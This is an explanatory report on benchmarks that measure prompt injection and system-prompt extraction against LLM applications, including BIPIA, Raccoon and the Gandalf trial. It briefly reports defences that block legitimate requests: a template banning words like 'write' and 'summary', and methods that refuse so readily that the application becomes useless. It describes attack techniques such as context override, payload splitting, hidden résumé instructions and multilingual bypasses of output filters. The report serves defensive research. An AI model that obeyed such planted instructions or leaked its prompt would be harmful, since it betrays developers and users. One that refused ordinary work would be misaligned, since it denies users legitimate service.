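# Benchmarks for attacks on LLM-integrated applications across scenarios and defence levels

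## What these benchmarks test and how they are laid out

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to the text it receives. An LLM-integrated application is software that sends an LLM the developer's instructions together with user input or outside content, and uses the reply. Examples include customer service chatbots, tools that screen job applications, search engines that answer in full sentences, and assistants that read and write email.

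In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a model's input to make it do something the developer or user did not ask for. Researchers measure how often these attacks work using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with a fixed scoring method. Some benchmarks test attacks on several applications, give each application several defences in turn, and report the attack success rate for every combination.

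### Instructions and data in one text

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The application joins the developer's system prompt (standing instructions about the assistant's job and manners), the user's request and the text of the emails, and sends the result to the model. It then shows the model's reply to the user. If the assistant has tools, which are functions the model can call, such as "send a message" or "search the calendar", the application may also carry out an action specified in the reply.

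The developer and the user have a right to give the assistant orders and the senders of the emails do not, but all their words reach the model in the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely, because a database can treat a form entry as data whatever it contains. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates an order from a quotation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

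Developers label the parts of the input by putting markers around the emails and using role tags that models learn in training. These tags distinguish the system prompt from the user's words and from material that a tool has fetched. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models still misidentify the role of a piece of text.

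Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an action without containing any instruction. For example, an email that gives a false address for a meeting could lead the assistant to put the wrong address in the calendar, even though it did exactly what its user asked.

### Direct and indirect injection

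The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by who carries them out. In direct injection, the attacker is the application's user, who types the attack into it. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in something the application will read, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the user is often the victim. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* (Ho) gives an everyday example of each. A customer coaxes a service chatbot into producing offensive content, and an email assistant follows a hidden prompt and reveals confidential data.

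Ho calls all direct attacks "jailbreaks". NIST uses the term only for attempts to get around restrictions on what a model may produce. The narrower definition is helpful here because an injection need not ask for anything forbidden. For example, it may ask the application to forward an email, which is harmless unless the wrong person requests it.

Email is an unusually easy route for indirect attacks, since anyone who knows an address can send text to it. NIST lists demonstrations in which a planted message makes a model forward mail to the attacker or send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's contacts. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

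### The main kinds of defence

Most defences in the benchmarks belong to one of six kinds.

- Instructions in the system prompt tell the model to disregard any commands that appear in emails, documents or web pages.
- Marking of untrusted text sets outside content apart with delimiters, tags or a change of format, so that the model can recognise it as data.
- Input and output classifiers are programs that look for signs of an attack in the text entering the model or in the text leaving it.
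- A second language model, in the role of judge, reads the input or the proposed action and decides whether it fits what the user wanted.
- Training alters the model itself, usually through fine-tuning (a further round of training) on examples where the correct reply ignores a planted instruction.
- Limits on what the application may do leave the model as it is and restrict the damage, for instance by blocking certain actions in ordinary code or asking the user to confirm them.

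Companies combine these defences. Microsoft (2025) describes its first layer against indirect injection as hardened system prompts and a marking technique called Spotlighting. Next comes a detection tool, followed by user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of exfiltrating data. David C emphasises the fixed rules most. While an assistant is reading mail from strangers, it should have access only to tools that strangers could safely be allowed to use.

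Each of these measures has drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and tested eight of the methods. It found none that combined strong protection with good performance on the application's intended tasks and a short response time. Some of the methods that police the application's actions cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended system, and others refused so readily that the application became useless for complex tasks.

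### Scenarios, defence levels and cells

A benchmark that tests each application with each defence forms a grid, with scenarios along one side. A scenario consists of the application under attack, its task, context and tools, and the attacker's goal. For example, an outsider trying to trick an email assistant into forwarding a private message is one scenario, and an outsider trying to get a false summary from the same assistant is another.

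The other axis lists the defence levels, which are the protective configurations that the benchmark compares, from no defence to several combined. The levels need not be ordered by strength. For example, a classifier and a stricter system prompt can be two separate levels even if neither is plainly stronger.

One combination of scenario, defence level and model is a cell. For each cell the benchmark reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal:

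$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

Each benchmark sets its own definition of an attempt and of the goal, so equal rates from two benchmarks need not mean equal danger.

The table below shows the smallest possible grid, with invented figures. It has two scenarios, two defence levels and one model, with 200 attack attempts in each cell.

| Scenario | No defence | Input classifier |
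|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 120 successes, ASR 60% | 20 successes, ASR 10% |
| Document summariser | 60 successes, ASR 30% | 50 successes, ASR 25% |

The ASR of the first cell is 120 divided by 200, or 60 per cent, and the other three are calculated in the same way. A pooled score is an average over many cells. Here the attacks succeeded in 250 of 800 attempts, so the pooled ASR is 31.25 per cent, which does not show that the ASR fell by 50 points for the email assistant and by only 5 for the summariser. Averaging the four percentages gives the same result if every cell has the same number of attempts. Otherwise the two results generally differ, because cells with more attempts count for more in the pooled score.

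ASR needs to be paired with a measure of utility, because an assistant that refuses to read any email is immune to malicious email. Utility is how well the application still does its legitimate work with a defence in place. Benchmarks usually measure it by running the ordinary task with no attack present and comparing the result with that of the undefended application. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside content, which does little harm to utility when the user's request already contains everything the application needs to know. Real assistants often have to act on what they read. For example, an assistant can't "reply to Anna's questions" if it isn't allowed to act on Anna's email.

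### Open-Prompt-Injection: a formal description

Early work on prompt injection consisted mostly of case studies showing that a particular trick worked on a particular product. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) replaced these with a general description that makes an attack's success measurable.

They begin with a target task, the work that the user wants done. It has an instruction $s^t$ and some data $x^t$. The application joins the two and sends them to the model $f$, which returns

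$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one piece of text after another. The attacker has a different task in mind, the injected task, with its own instruction $s^e$ and data $x^e$. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is any procedure that turns the original data into compromised data:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application does not detect the change and computes $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. The attack succeeds if the model performs the injected task instead of the target task.

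One example is a hiring manager who uses an application to check whether applicants have three years' experience with a certain programming tool. The target instruction is the manager's question, and the target data is the text of a résumé. A dishonest applicant adds text to the résumé, invisible to a human reader, telling the model to answer yes. In this threat model, the attacker can change only the data, not the instruction or the model, and does not know the application's internal details. The framework therefore describes indirect injection, and the attacker gets one attempt without seeing the result.

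Liu and colleagues built the benchmark from seven standard language tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hateful text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each task served as both a target task and an injected task, which gives 49 pairings. Every injected task has known correct answers, so the benchmark can score an attack automatically. The full evaluation covered five attacks, ten defences and ten models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4. They presented the benchmark at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024 and released the software as Open-Prompt-Injection.

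The benchmark does not cover every combination of attack, defence and model. Only the strongest attack, which combines three of the simpler ones, was tested on all ten models, and the defences were tested almost entirely on GPT-4. The defences' effectiveness varied by target task, so a single figure for each would have been a poor guide. Attacks are scored from 0 to 1 by the model's performance on the injected task, with higher scores better for the attacker. Without a defence, the score was between 0.73 and 0.76 for every target task. Adding a warning to the instruction lowered it to 0.13 when the target task was hate detection, but only from 0.75 to 0.73 when it was summarising. Paraphrasing the data before it reaches the model lowered the score to 0.16 for summarising, but only to 0.46 for grammar correction.

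Paraphrasing also cut the application's score on legitimate grammar correction from 0.48 to 0.01, because rewording a text before checking it removes the errors that the user wanted to find. The score on sentiment classification fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

Detection involved a similar trade-off between security and utility. When the researchers asked GPT-4 itself to decide whether each piece of data was safe to admit, it caught every attack but also rejected 15 per cent of clean texts in sentiment classification and 93 per cent in hate detection. Another method gave the model a small test instruction along with the data and flagged the data if the model did not follow that instruction. This caught nearly all of the combined attacks with few false alarms, but it missed up to 86 per cent of some simpler attacks when the target task was grammar correction.

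### BIPIA: five applications that read outside content

The seven tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection are textbook exercises in language processing. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark with five scenarios closer to products that people use: answering questions about emails, about web pages and about tables, summarising news, and helping with faulty code. Some of the material is real, including emails, news articles and questions from programmers.

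The 250 attacker goals consist of five specific instructions for each of 30 types of text attack and 20 types of code attack. Some text attacks are meant to divert the model to an unrelated task, some to distort its answer to the question it was asked, and some to achieve a specific malicious aim, such as advertising fake antivirus software in a news summary. The researchers reserved half of the attack types for training defences and tested on the other half. They placed each test instruction at the beginning, middle and end of the outside content, which produced 86,250 test prompts.

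All 25 models they tested were vulnerable to some degree, with an average ASR of 11.8 per cent. GPT-4, then the most capable, had the highest ASR, at 31.0 per cent. More capable models tended to have a higher overall ASR (a correlation of 0.64), and Liu and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between attack success and model size. Both teams suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following the attacker's. A low ASR in these early tests could therefore reflect poor instruction-following as easily as safety.

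Attack success depended on the application as well as the model. Against WizardLM-70B, an open model, 0.5 per cent of attacks succeeded in questions about web pages and 18.2 per cent in summarising. Yi and colleagues suspect that the layout of the prompt explains the difference. In the question-answering applications the user's question comes after the outside content, while in the summariser nothing follows it.

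They then tried two defences that leave the model unchanged. One adds worked examples to the prompt to show the model how to reply without following planted instructions. The other moves the outside content into an earlier turn of the conversation, away from the user's request. Both also include a reminder not to obey instructions in the outside content. The attack success rates (ASRs) for GPT-4 were as follows.

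| Scenario | No defence | Worked examples | Earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about emails | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Questions about web pages | 27.9% | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| Questions about tables | 34.7% | 32.4% | 29.7% |
| Summarising news | 39.2% | 30.8% | 18.1% |
| Help with code | 28.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Overall | 31.0% | 24.1% | 20.6% |

Without the defence, attacks succeed at almost the same rate on web pages and code. Moving the content to an earlier turn stops nearly all the attacks on code but very few of those on web pages. The overall score weights each scenario by its number of prompts, so web pages, tables and news count three times as much as code. A different weighting would change the defence's overall score.

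A defence can also make attacks more successful. On Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, the worked examples raised the ASR for emails from 12.4 to 23.5 per cent. Fine-tuning did far better, and its best version cut the overall ASR of the two models the team tried it on to about half a per cent. That version reduced Vicuna-13B's general ability somewhat, lowering its score on a ten-point test of conversation from 5.2 to 4.6, while the smaller Vicuna-7B lost nothing.

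Both benchmarks use models that are now several generations old and static attacks, which are fixed in advance and reused unchanged against every defence. A near-zero ASR after fine-tuning therefore shows protection only against attackers who do not know that the defence exists. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer defences and still found that protection on one task often fails to carry over to another. Later benchmarks added tools, so that a successful attack could lead to an action and not just a bad answer. They also added adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to how the defended application behaves.

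## Raccoon: stealing an application's instructions, with and without a defence

The attackers in Open-Prompt-Injection and BIPIA try to change what an application does, while an attacker using prompt extraction tries to obtain its system prompt. This attacker is a user of the application, so the attack is a form of direct injection. It succeeds if the model reveals instructions that the developer meant to keep private.

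Developers worry about the theft of their instructions because the system prompt is often most of the product. For example, a custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and can publish in OpenAI's store. Anyone who obtains those instructions can copy it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) warns of such cloning and reports that between 88.5 and 95.3 per cent of custom GPTs leaked their instructions, depending on the category.

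Some system prompts also contain credentials. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, attacked 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. On each platform, between 81 and 93.5 per cent of the applications leaked their system prompts. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and 1.6 per cent contained credentials, such as keys to other companies' services. One popular travel planner leaked its developer's key to a mapping service. About 52 per cent of the developers whose applications leaked had told the model to keep its instructions secret.

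### Applications, attacks and defences

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much such instructions help by running the same attacks on applications with and without them. They collected more than 48,000 custom GPTs from websites that list them, drew 200 at random and obtained the instructions of 197. They gave each set of instructions to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4-1106 and three versions of GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini-Pro, and the open models Llama-2-70b-chat and Mixtral 8x7B. The four digits in an OpenAI model's name give the month and day of its release, so GPT-4-1106 dates from 6 November 2023.

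The attacks fall into 14 categories, which the team adapted from two large collections of earlier prompt attacks. The categories include prefix injection, which dictates how the reply should begin; distractor instructions, which add irrelevant requests; and payload splitting, which divides the request into pieces. Two members of the team wrote at least five attacks for each category, and the team kept the best three from each, making 42 single attacks. The team also built ten compound attacks, each combining two categories.

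Raccoon's 14 defence templates come from Twitter, GitHub and the custom GPTs. Each is text in the system prompt telling the model to protect its instructions. They range from a few sentences to long sets of rules written like a computer program. Raccoon doesn't test classifiers, extra training or limits on what the application can do.

Raccoon tests single and compound attacks, each with and without a defence. It can show how defences affect different models and attacks, but because every score pools the 197 applications, it can't show whether a tutoring application leaks more easily than a travel planner.

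### How Raccoon counts a leak

Raccoon compares the model's reply with the application's instructions using ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap that researchers developed for judging summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Recall is the length of that series as a share of the original:

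$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{words in the longest common subsequence}}{\text{words in the instructions}}$$

An attack succeeds if recall is above 0.8. The calculation leaves out the defence text, so the attacker gets no credit for copying it.

Suppose the instructions are the ten words "Answer politely, cite the manual and never discuss competitors' prices". A reply that repeats the sentence with "mention" in place of "discuss" shares nine of them, so recall is 0.9 and the attack succeeds. Another reply might be "It has to be courteous, quote the handbook and avoid talk of what rivals charge". This gives the attacker the same information, but the only shared words are "the" and "and", so recall is 0.2 and Raccoon counts the attack as a failure.

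For each attack $a$, the attack success rate $\text{ASR}(a)$ is the share of the 197 applications that leak their instructions. Raccoon summarises a set of attacks $A$, divided into categories $C$, in three ways.

- The worst-case score is the ASR of the single most successful attack:

$$S_{\text{max}} = \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a)$$

- The average score takes the best attack from each category and averages their ASRs:

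$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\ \max_{a \in A_c} \text{ASR}(a)$$

- The share of working categories counts those whose best attack succeeds more than half the time:

$$S_{\text{work}} = \frac{\text{number of categories with best ASR above } 0.5}{|C|}$$

For the defended settings, the researchers calculate each summary separately for every template and then average the 14 results.

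The three summaries can differ widely for one model. For single attacks on GPT-3.5-1106 without a defence, the best category scored 0.84, the average was 0.32, and only one category, a share of 0.07, worked more than half the time. An attacker who knew which category to use could still steal the instructions of most of the applications. (A share of 0.07 is one in 15, so Raccoon probably counts a plain request, which its appendix also lists, as an extra category.) Even the average uses the best attack in each category, chosen with hindsight, so it is higher than the share of all attempts that succeed and is not comparable with BIPIA's overall ASR.

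### Results on models from 2023 and early 2024

The average scores in the four settings were as follows.

| Model | Single, no defence | Single, defended | Compound, no defence | Compound, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
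| GPT-3.5-1106 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Without a defence, every model had at least one single attack that worked on 84 per cent or more of the applications. Gemini-Pro and GPT-4-1106 looked equally exposed to single attacks, with the same average (0.54) and the same share of working categories (0.53). With a defence, Gemini-Pro's average fell to 0.23 and GPT-4-1106's to 0.01.

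Under compound attacks, GPT-4-1106 was the most exposed of the seven models without a defence, at 0.66, and the least exposed with one, at 0.01. Even the most successful compound attack then worked on only 5 per cent of applications, compared with 96 per cent without the defence.

As in Open-Prompt-Injection and BIPIA, more capable models were generally easier to attack without a defence. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the defences worked so well on GPT-4-1106 because OpenAI had given its 1106 models stronger safety training. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that models which follow instructions well tend to reveal their prompts when asked, unless the developer has forbidden it.

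The choice of compound attacks also affects the undefended ranking. Raccoon builds them from five attack categories, selected largely by their performance on GPT-4-1106. One of these, payload splitting, worked only on that model but is part of four of the ten compound attacks. The other models' averages therefore include several attacks with little chance of success. This may explain why GPT-4-1106 ranked as the most exposed, but it doesn't explain the drop from 0.66 to 0.01.

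Against Gemini-Pro, single attacks had a higher average score than compound attacks without a defence (0.54 against 0.37), but a lower one with a defence (0.23 against 0.32). The researchers theorise that compound attacks are better at evading defences but harder for a model to follow. They also report that compound attacks did better than single ones against all five proprietary models when defended. The worst-case scores support this, but compound attacks had slightly lower averages than single ones against GPT-3.5-0613 and GPT-3.5-0125.

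The defences did little to protect the two open models. The best attack on Llama-2-70b-chat succeeded 95 per cent of the time without a defence and 90 per cent with one, though the share of attack categories that worked fell from 87 to 63 per cent.

### The missing measure of utility

Longer defences generally protected better, and with the longest ones GPT-4-1106 resisted almost every attack. But Raccoon has no utility score, so its results don't show whether a defence also blocks legitimate requests. One of the long templates in the appendix tells the model to deny access if a request relates to any of a long list of terms that could reveal sensitive information. The list includes "write", "create" and "summary". A writing assistant that applied this rule too broadly would turn away many ordinary users.

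Yang and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with LeakBench, a benchmark of 50 system prompts and about 5,000 legitimate requests. They tested seven defences, and a language model scored leakage and the quality of ordinary replies from 1 to 10. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, four defences that add text to the prompt kept reply quality between 7.1 and 7.6 but left leakage between 5.6 and 7.1. Two others, which replace the readable prompt with learned numerical inputs, both cut leakage to 1.1, but their reply quality was only 5.3 and 4.4.

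### Leaks that text overlap misses

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses a broader definition of a leak. It includes any unauthorised reconstruction of the protected instructions, whether word for word or only equivalent in meaning, and whether it takes one query or several.

The difference can be large. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) ran 59 of Raccoon's attack prompts on three newer OpenAI models, using 30 system prompts written in the style of real applications. It scored the replies by ROUGE-L recall, with a stricter threshold of 0.9, and also had a language model judge whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the instructions. The table gives the average ASR.

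| Model | Text overlap, no defence | Judge, no defence | Judge, told not to reveal the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61% | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 27% | 11% |

GPT-5-mini was the safest of the three by text overlap, but according to the judge it leaked more often than GPT-4o-mini. The results differ because GPT-5-mini usually gave away the content in different words. Judge errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points. Some of Raccoon's low scores, including the 0.01 for GPT-4-1106, could hide similar leaks.

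The scoring problem extends to defences that look for copied text. An output filter that blocks any reply repeating five consecutive words of the prompt cut the judged ASR for GPT-4.1-mini from 59 to 3 per cent. When Jawad and Brunel used a multilingual version of the same attacks, the ASR with the filter was 48 per cent. Their defence, a short addition to the system prompt that a language model refines through repeated trials, reduced the ASR to 5 and 6 per cent in the two tests.

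### Fixed and adaptive attackers since 2025

Raccoon's attacks are static, and static tests on newer models have given widely varying results. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a fixed set of attacks succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 19 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude model was more vulnerable than GPT-4o to single techniques but resisted combined ones fairly well. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one technique extracted 80 per cent of long system prompts and 68 per cent of short ones from GPT-4.1.

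*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Raccoon's fixed attacks with an AI agent that chooses each attack based on what has worked so far. It scored each extracted prompt by how close its meaning was to the original's, with 1 as a perfect match. Limited to three attempts, Raccoon's attacks scored higher on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 vs. 0.752), while the agent scored slightly higher on GPT-4o (0.727 vs. 0.701). On five deployed assistants, the agent averaged 0.703 and Raccoon's attacks 0.606.

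The agent also attacked four frontier models at three defence levels. The average similarity was 0.719 with no defence, 0.676 with a simple instruction to keep the prompt secret, and 0.587 with a detailed description of known attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score, from 0.600 to 0.616. None of the models came close to the near-total protection that GPT-4-1106 had in Raccoon. But the scores are not directly comparable with Raccoon's, because a vague description of an application can resemble its prompt in meaning without revealing much of it.

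Adaptive attacks also succeed against recent models that have only their built-in safeguards. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), each model attacked a copy of itself, making ten attempts per round. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed all the target information within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted longer but eventually revealed all three planted secrets in a single reply.

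The broadest test so far, from November 2026, is *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026). It hid a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and ordered each model to protect it. An AI agent, with some human guidance, extracted the code from 296 of them. Another 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. The remaining 50, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and other recent frontier models, did not leak it. Newer versions weren't always safer. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 leaked the code, although GPT-5 did not.

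A model that resists attacks in one test may fail in another. OpenAI (2025) reported a perfect score for o3 in a test of whether models reveal a hidden password, but o3 was among the 296 models that leaked the code to Serpa and colleagues. They caution that the 50 models that didn't leak it may still be vulnerable to attacks the agent didn't try.

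## Gandalf: three applications, six defence levels and randomly assigned players

Raccoon's attacks did not adapt to the application's replies, and its measure of success missed paraphrased leaks. Gandalf, a web game, avoids both problems. Players chat with an application and try to extract a secret password from its system prompt. They read each reply before writing the next prompt, so they can adapt their attacks. To move on, they must type the password into a separate box, so a leak counts even if the reply only hinted at the word.

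The game belongs to Lakera, which sells protection for AI applications and is now part of the security firm Check Point. Lakera's *Who is Gandalf* reports more than 200,000 players in roughly the first 20 days after the game's launch in May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised version that the company ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024. This version collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level. The team called the dataset Gandalf-RCT, after the randomised controlled trials used in medicine, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

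### Three setups and six levels

The trial used three applications, which Pfister and colleagues call setups.

- The general chatbot answers questions on any subject.
- The summariser returns a one-sentence summary of whatever text the player submits. The text stands in for a hostile document, so this setup imitates indirect injection.
- The topic-bound bot discusses only wizards, much as a customer service bot might discuss only its company's products.

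The imitation is imperfect, because the players, unlike most indirect attackers, could read the summary and try again.

Each setup has six defence levels.

- Level A has no defence. The model knows the password and has no instruction to keep it secret.
- Level B, the weak prompt, adds a short passage to the system prompt about what the model should or shouldn't do.
- Level C1 combines the weak prompt with a substring check, a piece of ordinary code that blocks the reply if it contains the password or if the player's message breaks a simple rule about words.
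- Level C2 combines the weak prompt with an LLM checker. This is a second call to the same model, which reads the message and the reply and judges whether the player has obtained the password.
- Level C3 replaces the weak prompt with a strong one, which sets out the rules at length and includes examples.
- Level D combines the strong prompt with both checks and blocks the reply if either check objects.

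All players start at level A and continue to B. The three C levels follow in random order, and only players who beat all three go on to D. A short description at each level gives players a hint about the defence in use.

### What random assignment makes comparable

The software randomly assigned each player a setup, a model and an order for the C levels. The OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 (the 0125 release that Raccoon also tested), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

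In an ordinary public game, the best players might choose the hardest version and make its defences look weaker than they are. Random assignment gives each setup and each model players with about the same mix of skill and patience. If players get further with one setup than another, the setup is the likely cause, apart from chance.

The randomly assigned groups are fully comparable only at the start, because players who fail a level drop out and those who remain are no longer a random sample. Between 86 and 89 per cent of players pass level A, so comparisons at level B are still nearly fair, but the groups differ more after that. GPT-4o-mini was harder to beat at level B than the other two models, so the players who got past it were probably better on average. For this reason, Pfister and colleagues compare models at the C levels only by how much protection each defence adds to level B.

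The random order also means that no C level always comes first, when players have had the least practice. But a player who reaches the LLM checker second has already beaten the substring check or the strong prompt, so a strict comparison of the three would use only the first C level that each player reached.

### Sessions instead of single prompts

Pfister and colleagues analyse the game with D-SEC, the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model. A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they can do. The three parties in D-SEC are attackers, legitimate users and a developer who adds a defence to an application. Attackers and users both work in sessions of one or more prompts, and an attacker can learn from each reply. D-SEC measures attackers and users separately.

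The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attacker sessions that end without success. For $n$ sessions, with $B_i = 1$ if session $i$ fails and $B_i = 0$ if it succeeds,

$$\text{AFR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i$$

Attacks per exploit (APE) is the average number of prompts in a successful session. If session $i$ contains $N_i$ prompts,

$$\text{APE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,(1-B_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-B_i)}$$

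The session completion rate (SCR) measures utility. It is the share of legitimate sessions that the defence doesn't block. For $m$ user sessions, with $U_j = 1$ if the defence blocks session $j$,

$$\text{SCR} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} U_j$$

If every attacker session were a single prompt, AFR would be one minus the usual attack success rate (ASR). With longer sessions, the two values can differ widely. Suppose ten people play a level. Four succeed, after 2, 5, 9 and 24 prompts, and six give up after 10 prompts each. The AFR is 0.6 and the APE is 40 divided by 4, or 10. Only 4 of the 100 prompts worked, so the ASR per prompt would be 4 per cent, even though 40 per cent of the players beat the level.

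AFR also depends on the players' patience, since a session counts as a failed attack when the player stops playing. Bored players could return to the ordinary game at any time, whereas a real attacker with something to gain might carry on for longer.

D-SEC combines security and utility in one score for the developer:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda R$$

Here $Q$ is security, measured by AFR, and $R$ is utility, measured by SCR. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, for a developer who cares only about security, to 1, for one who cares only about utility.

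### Narrower applications were harder to attack

The table shows the average number of levels that players solved, followed by the AFR at level B.

| Setup | Levels solved, GPT-3.5 | Levels solved, GPT-4o-mini | Levels solved, GPT-4 | AFR at B, GPT-3.5 | AFR at B, GPT-4o-mini | AFR at B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 68% | 81% | 53% |
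| Topic-bound | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 34% | 73% | 52% |

With every model, players made the most progress against the general chatbot and the least against the summariser. The number of levels solved is the better evidence because it includes players who left early.

Pfister and colleagues conclude that developers can make an application safer by narrowing what it does. The trial supports this, but the setups differ in more than breadth. At level B, the general chatbot's prompt forbids the model to tell anyone the password. The topic-bound bot's prompt forbids talk of the password and of anything unrelated to wizards. The summariser's prompt gives no instruction about the password. It tells the model to summarise and gives three worked examples, one of which summarises a request for the password without answering it. Part of the gap at level B may therefore come from the wording of the defence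 or from the examples.

Different kinds of attack also worked better in different setups. Context override, which tells the model to disregard earlier instructions, was much more successful against the summariser than against the general chatbot. In the two setups without the summariser, some of the most successful attacks asked for partial information, used indirect wording or requested fiction. An attack set of only context overrides would have made the general chatbot look safer than it was.

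### Three defences that stop different attacks

The C levels received different prompts in the live game, so the team ran a second experiment to compare them on the same ones. The team took the last prompt from every C-level session in the general and topic-bound setups, removed duplicates and sent each prompt to all three C levels. They excluded prompts that the weak prompt alone could stop. A reply counted as blocked if it contained a standard refusal phrase. This method doesn't work well for summaries, so the experiment left out the summariser.

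At least one of the three defences blocked 87 per cent of these attacks, but only 14.5 per cent were blocked by all three. Each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed, which is the case for combining them.

How much the defences hinder legitimate use depends on the users. To measure this, the researchers ran two sets of legitimate requests on the general chatbot. One is a random sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the other is 60 requests that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks, such as a question about how to protect a password. The next table shows the developer's score $V$ on these 60 requests for three ways of combining the defences.

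| Weight on users ($\lambda$) | Block if any defence objects | Block only if all three object | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The table's rows range from optimising only for security at the top to only for utility at the bottom. Blocking a request when any of the three defences flags it stops 87 per cent of the attacks but lets through only 62 per cent of the borderline requests. Blocking only when all three flag it affects almost no users but stops few attacks. The team searched every possible rule to find the best one for each weight. At a weight of 0.75, the best rule does not block a request flagged only by the substring check or only by the LLM checker.

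SCR counts only blocked requests, but a defence in the system prompt can also change the replies that users receive. With the strong prompt, GPT-4's replies had a median length 85 per cent that of its undefended replies. Pfister and colleagues take this as a sign of lower quality, though a shorter reply isn't necessarily worse.

### Ending a session after three flags

A defence can also use what happened earlier in the session. The simplest such defence counts the prompts it flags as attacks and ends the session when the count reaches a limit.

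To test this on the attackers who had been hardest to stop, the team selected successful sessions whose final prompt had escaped all three C defences and checked every earlier prompt in them. With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, the system would have ended 75 per cent of these sessions before the attack succeeded.

This figure comes from a replay of recorded games, and the players didn't know about the limit. Real attackers who knew about it might send fewer suspicious prompts or start again with a new account.

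Legitimate users can reach the limit too. Pfister and colleagues assume that the defence flags each harmless request with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A session of $L$ requests then survives a limit of $T$ flags with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{L}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{L-k}$$

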